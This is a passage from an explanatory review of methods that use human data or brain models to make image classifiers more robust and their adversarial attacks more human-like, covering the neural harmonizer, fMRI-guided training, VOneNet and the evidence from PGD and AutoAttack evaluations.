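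One suggestion is to try classifiers that learn what images of each class look like, and not only how to tell the classes apart. This gives them some basis for classifying images that aren't close to any photograph, which adversarial training doesn't directly cover. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, such classifiers predicted people's answers to controversial images better than ordinary ones did, but nobody has yet tested this with models that handle the full range of ImageNet classes.

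## Can training on human data direct attacks towards features people use?

Adversarial training makes a model withstand larger perturbations, but it does not specify which parts of an image the model should rely on. Other methods get that information from people or animals, using maps of the features people mark or recordings of brain activity. Training on the maps appears to direct attacks towards the marked features, but the evidence comes from fairly small models and a weak attack. Nobody appears to have tested whether the resulting attacks affect people more.

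### How the neural harmonizer works

The neural harmonizer, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds a term to a model's training loss. The term grows when the model's gradient is strong in different places from those that ClickMe players marked. For each image x with label y, training works as follows:

1. Calculate the gradient map g(f_θ, x) = ∇ₓf_θ(x), which shows how strongly the output of the model f, with weights θ, responds to each pixel.
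2. Take the human feature importance map φ for the same image.
3. Make a series of smaller, blurred copies of both maps. Pᵢ stands for the copy at level i, and level 1 is the full-size map.
4. Standardise each copy by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, written z, and then set all negative values to zero, written ⁺.
5. Measure the L2 distance between the two maps at each level, and add up the distances.

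The full loss is

λ₁ × Σᵢ ‖z(Pᵢ(g(f_θ, x)))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(φ))⁺‖₂ + L(f_θ(x), y) + λ₂ × Σⱼ θⱼ²

The second term, L, is the usual classification loss, and the third discourages large weights. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the first and third terms count.

The smaller, blurred copies make the comparison less sensitive to imprecise painting. If players painted a monkey's eye and the model's gradient peaks a few pixels to the side, the full-size maps differ but the smaller copies match. Setting negative values to zero limits the comparison to areas of above-average importance in the players' map or the model's.

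Standardising removes any difference in overall strength between the two maps. Suppose players' marks give the eyes, muzzle, body and background of a monkey photograph the values 8, 4, 0 and 0, and the model's gradient map gives them 1, 1, 1 and 5. After step 4, the players' map becomes 1.51, 0.30, 0 and 0, and the model's becomes 0, 0, 0 and 1.73, so the distance between them is about 2.3. If the model's values were 80, 40, 0 and 0, the distance would be zero, even though its gradient would be far larger. A larger gradient generally makes a model easier to fool with a small perturbation. The harmonizer therefore trains the location of the gradient directly, and any change in the size of successful attacks is a side effect.

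Fel and colleagues trained on all the ImageNet training images but applied the first term only to those with a ClickMe map. Harmonising their vision transformer raised its agreement with people from 28.7% to 72.6% of the agreement between two groups of people, and made it 4% more accurate. The paths by which its attention drew on the image hardly changed, and their correlation with ClickMe maps was 0.39 before harmonising and 0.38 after. They infer that harmonising changes how the transformer uses information in its decisions, not where it directs its attention.

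### Attacks on harmonised models

Linsley and colleagues trained 14 harmonised models for their survey of attacks, but the models use only six network designs. The table gives gradient agreement as a percentage of the agreement between two groups of people.

| Network | Versions | ImageNet accuracy | Gradient agreement with ClickMe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 1 | 69.3% | 61.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 77.2% | 45.0% |
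| EfficientNet-B0 | 1 | 77.5% | 52.3% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B16) | 1 | 75.7% | 72.6% |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 6 | 75.4–75.9% | 71.1–74.5% |
| MaxViT Tiny | 4 | 78.1–78.6% | 45.3–59.0% |

Versions of the same design differ in how much weight the loss gave to the human maps. For MaxViT, raising this weight from 1 to 10 increased agreement from 45.3% to 59.0% and lowered accuracy by half a point. For ConvNeXt, agreement was already above 70% at the lowest weight and showed no clear trend as the weight increased.

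On average, attacks on the harmonised models had higher adversarial alignment than attacks on any other model in the survey. In one example, the attack distorted a monkey's face and left the rest of the picture unchanged.

The harmonised ResNet-50 had a perturbation tolerance of 14.69, about 61% of the 23.95 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The units of both tolerances are uncertain, but their ratio is more trustworthy because the two models shared a training setup. Linsley and colleagues describe the harmonised model as 14% more accurate on ImageNet, apparently meaning percentage points.

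This comparison does not show how much harmonising raised tolerance, because it lacks the figure for an ordinary ResNet-50 trained in the same way. Linsley and colleagues say that harmonising significantly improved tolerance and plot the change, but they do not state that figure. An increase is plausible even though the loss ignores the gradient's size, since Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues made a network more robust just by concentrating its gradient on edges.

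### What counts as independent evidence

The harmonizer trains a model's gradient to match ClickMe maps, and adversarial alignment measures how closely attacks match the same maps. The attack follows the gradient for only three steps, so the perturbation probably stays close to the pattern that training shaped. Training therefore optimizes almost directly for a high score. The result does show that the effect extends to new photographs, because the test images came from ImageNet's validation set, while the training maps belonged to training images. The models also did not satisfy the loss merely by adding the same image-dependent quantity to every class score. That would not have affected attacks on their probabilities, and the attacks on harmonised models did change.

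A longer attack would be a harder test. The loss constrains the gradient only at the training photographs, and the gradient changes as the attack changes the image. After 100 steps, changing the background might become an easier way to fool the model.

In one of two checks with other human data, Fel and colleagues found that harmonised networks agreed better with Clicktionary maps, which cover 200 photographs that the ClickMe maps do not. Clicktionary is a slightly different game, but it still measures which parts of an image players choose to reveal.

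The second check measured how people and networks use the features. As more of an object became visible, the harmonised transformer's accuracy rose at a more human-like rate, although the loss did not require this. This is the best evidence that harmonising changes more than the location of the gradient. But it is not fully independent, because the experiment revealed the features that Clicktionary players had ranked highest, and a network trained to rely on such features has an advantage when it sees little else. The task was also easy, since the pictures came from five kinds of animal and five kinds of vehicle.

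Neither check used attacked images. Linsley and colleagues expect attacks on harmonised models to affect people as they affect the models, but they did not test this with viewers.

### Stronger attacks and larger models

Nobody appears to have published an AutoAttack result for a harmonised model. The survey used three-step PGD as its main attack, and one version of Hoak and colleagues' later AutoAttack comparison lists 118 models, none of them harmonised. The claim that harmonising makes models harder to fool therefore rests on weak attacks. The claim about location is less affected by weak attacks, but it also needs testing with a stronger one.

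The method does not seem to have been scaled up either. All 14 models learned from ImageNet alone, and the most accurate reached 78.6%, compared with nearly 90% for the best model in the survey. Linsley and colleagues did not harmonise models trained on other data because ClickMe covers only ImageNet pictures. Fel and colleagues left out CLIP because of the cost of training it, and thought it might need more human maps. Linsley and colleagues suggest generating approximate maps automatically for web images, but a model trained on those would learn the mistakes of the system that made them.

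*Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, a 2024 paper, combines adversarial training with maps of where people look. An ordinary penalty on the gradient's L2 norm did not bring the regions important to the model closer to these gaze maps, but a weighted penalty designed to match the maps did. This suggests that making the gradient smaller is not enough to move it to where people look, though success was again measured with the same kind of maps used in training.

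The other approach constrains the model instead of giving it human maps. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, examines 1-Lipschitz models, whose output cannot change by more than the input does. If this holds for every class score under the L2 norm, a perturbation with a norm of 0.5 can change the gap between two scores by at most 1, so it cannot change the prediction for an image whose correct class leads by more than 1. Fel reports a link between this kind of robustness and explanations that agree with human reasoning.

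### Guidance from brain recordings

Brain recordings contain information about how people process a whole image, without anyone having to mark the important parts. Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, used fMRI recordings of a person who had viewed nearly 10,000 photographs. Training needed far more images than that, so they first trained a network to predict the response of one brain region to any picture. They then trained a second network, a ResNet-18, to classify images and match the predicted responses at the same time, with the loss

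classification loss + α × ‖h(x) − r(x)‖₂²

Here h(x) is the second network's estimate of the brain response, r(x) is the response the first network predicts, and α sets the balance between the two tasks. Shao and colleagues repeated this for seven regions along the ventral visual stream, which supports object recognition. This pathway runs from the primary visual cortex (V1), which responds to simple features such as edges, to areas that respond to whole objects.

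Networks guided by later regions generally kept more of their accuracy under attack. Guidance from TO, a region towards the side of the brain, helped most, while V2 did no better than V1. The regions ranked similarly under PGD, FGSM, AutoAttack and two L2 attacks, and with recordings from three other people. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-100.

Training gave little or no benefit when the brain responses, from either V1 or TO, belonged to the wrong images, or when an untrained network supplied the targets. The gain therefore depends on matching each image with meaningful information about it. None of these controls supplied correct information from a source other than a brain, so a detailed description of each image might have helped as much. The ranking of regions is also uncertain, because the recordings from TO were the clearest and the easiest to predict.

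Shao and colleagues argue that brain guidance does more than smooth a network's output. They compared guided networks with equally smooth ones trained using weight decay, which penalises large weights. Perturbations made with an ordinary ResNet-18 fooled the guided networks less often than the weight-decay networks. However, the weight-decay networks represented images much as the ResNet-18 did, so its perturbations were bound to fool them more often. The result shows that guidance changes what a network learns, but it is weaker evidence that guidance makes the network harder to attack directly.

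### Whether coarse patterns explain the gain

Brain guidance also changes what successful perturbations look like. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, analysed the perturbations that fooled the guided networks and their controls. They broke each perturbation down into repeating light and dark patterns and measured how much of its energy fell into each range of spatial frequencies, from low (broad shapes) to high (fine detail).

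They then compared each network's share of energy in a range with the network's robustness. The table lists the four ranges where the correlation was statistically significant, for images 224 pixels wide.

| Cycles across the image | Width of one cycle | Correlation with robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | More than 64 pixels | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | 16 to 32 pixels | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 | 4 to 8 pixels | 0.98 |
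| 56 to 112 | 2 to 4 pixels | −0.81 |

The range from 28 to 56 cycles is called the "human channel" because an earlier study found that noise in this range disrupts human object recognition far more than noise outside it. The correlation of 0.98 might suggest that brain guidance works by teaching networks to use this channel.

To test this, Shao and colleagues trained new networks without brain data and altered 30% or 50% of the training images, keeping the structure in a chosen frequency range and scrambling it in the others. This made the networks rely more on the chosen range. But networks trained to favour the human channel became less robust, and the stronger version of the training reduced their robustness further. Favouring the lowest frequencies improved robustness modestly at best, even though it shifted the networks' reliance much further than brain guidance had. Favouring both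 ranges also reduced robustness.

Scrambling only the human channel reduced robustness, but by less than scrambling only the lowest frequencies. The networks trained on altered images were also little or no closer to the brain in how they represented similarities between pictures.

Shao and colleagues conclude that the change in frequencies is mostly a by-product of learning more brain-like representations. They suggest that the gain comes from how a network arranges images internally, with different views of one object close together and easy to separate from other objects. The experiment does not test that explanation. It also does not rule out that frequency preferences could help if they were built into a network's design, as they are in the visual system, instead of learned from partly scrambled pictures.

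All these networks were ResNet-18s that distinguished only 50 ImageNet classes. The analysis also does not show where in an image an attack falls, since a broad pattern can fall on the sky as easily as on a face. There is one hint that brain data can affect location. *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), a survey, reports that a network trained on both ImageNet and recordings from monkey V1 tended to focus more on the salient parts of an image. But those are not necessarily the parts people use to recognise the object, and the network's focus on them does not show where an attack would fall.

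### A simulated visual cortex

VOneNet builds knowledge of the brain into the network instead of training on recordings. *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020) first compared 30 CNNs with recordings from 102 neurons in monkey V1. Networks that predicted the neurons' responses better were also more accurate under very small perturbations, with a correlation of 0.85, or 0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks.

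They then replaced the first layers of a CNN with a fixed model of V1. Its filters respond to stripes of various widths and orientations, in proportions taken from measurements of real neurons. Two kinds of unit, which imitate two types of V1 cell, process the filters' output. The model adds random noise to each unit because a real neuron's response to the same input varies. The noise grows with the strength of the response. They trained the later layers on ImageNet in the usual way.

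The new front end made three different CNNs much more accurate under PGD attacks and only slightly less accurate on clean images. The largest L-infinity limit tested was 1/255, a quarter of the usual limit for ImageNet. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 withstood the attacks better than the VOneNet version, but the VOneNet had the best average score across attacks and ordinary corruptions such as blur.

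Random noise can make a network look robust by interfering with the attack, so Dapello and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random draws at every step. They also checked that more steps made the attack stronger and that larger perturbations eventually reduced accuracy to zero. The noise accounted for much of the robustness, but a large part remained when they switched it off during the attack. They infer that training with noise led the later layers to use more robust features.

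Hoak and colleagues left VOneNets out of their comparison because AutoAttack could not run on them, which they attribute to altered or masked gradients. This failure does not show that VOneNets are weak, and Dapello and colleagues' checks are evidence against the worst kind of masking. But similar checks can miss a lot. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's multi-scale defence also used random changes, and its measured accuracy kept falling even after evaluators had begun averaging the gradient. The robustness of VOneNets is therefore still uncertain.

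In *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024) presented a later version that adds a model of the retina and leaves out the noise, which should make attacks easier to run. They tested it only on common corruptions, so it doesn't settle the question. With both the retina and V1 models, accuracy on corrupted images rose by 18.5% relative to the standard network.

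### Size, location and effects on people

The harmonizer is the only one of these methods shown to change where attacks fall. The evidence that brain guidance makes attacks harder is stronger than for the harmonizer or VOneNet, because it includes tests with AutoAttack. The table adds adversarial training for comparison.

| Method | Size of successful attacks | Location of attacks | Tests with people |
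|---|---|---|---|
| Neural harmonizer | Larger, but measured mainly with a three-step attack | Moves onto features people marked | None with attacked images |
| Guidance from human fMRI | Higher accuracy under several attacks, including AutoAttack | Not measured | None with attacked images |
| VOneNet | Higher accuracy under PGD, but AutoAttack could not run | Not measured | Metamers only |
| Adversarial training | Larger, confirmed with AutoAttack | On the surroundings at least as much as the object | Large perturbations change what people report |

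In the metamer test, by Feather and colleagues, the network with a V1 front end did much worse than a similar network without one.

Adversarial training is the only method in the table whose attacks have been shown to change people's answers, but it does not concentrate attacks on the object. These two findings come from different attacks. Gaziv and colleagues, who showed the change in people's answers, used large perturbations towards a chosen animal, whose features could appear anywhere in the picture. Even so, an attack evidently does not need to stay on the marked features to affect people, and nobody knows whether staying on them is enough.

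An experiment could compare a standard, a harmonised and an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Researchers would use each model to attack the same animal photographs, with the same target classes and L2 norm, and ask people what they see. They would also show people control perturbations of the same size in the same places. If attacks on the harmonised model made people report the target class more often than the controls did, the model would share some of the features people use. If the attacks and controls both only made the animal harder to recognise, the harmonizer would have taught the model which parts of an image people look at, but not which features they use there.
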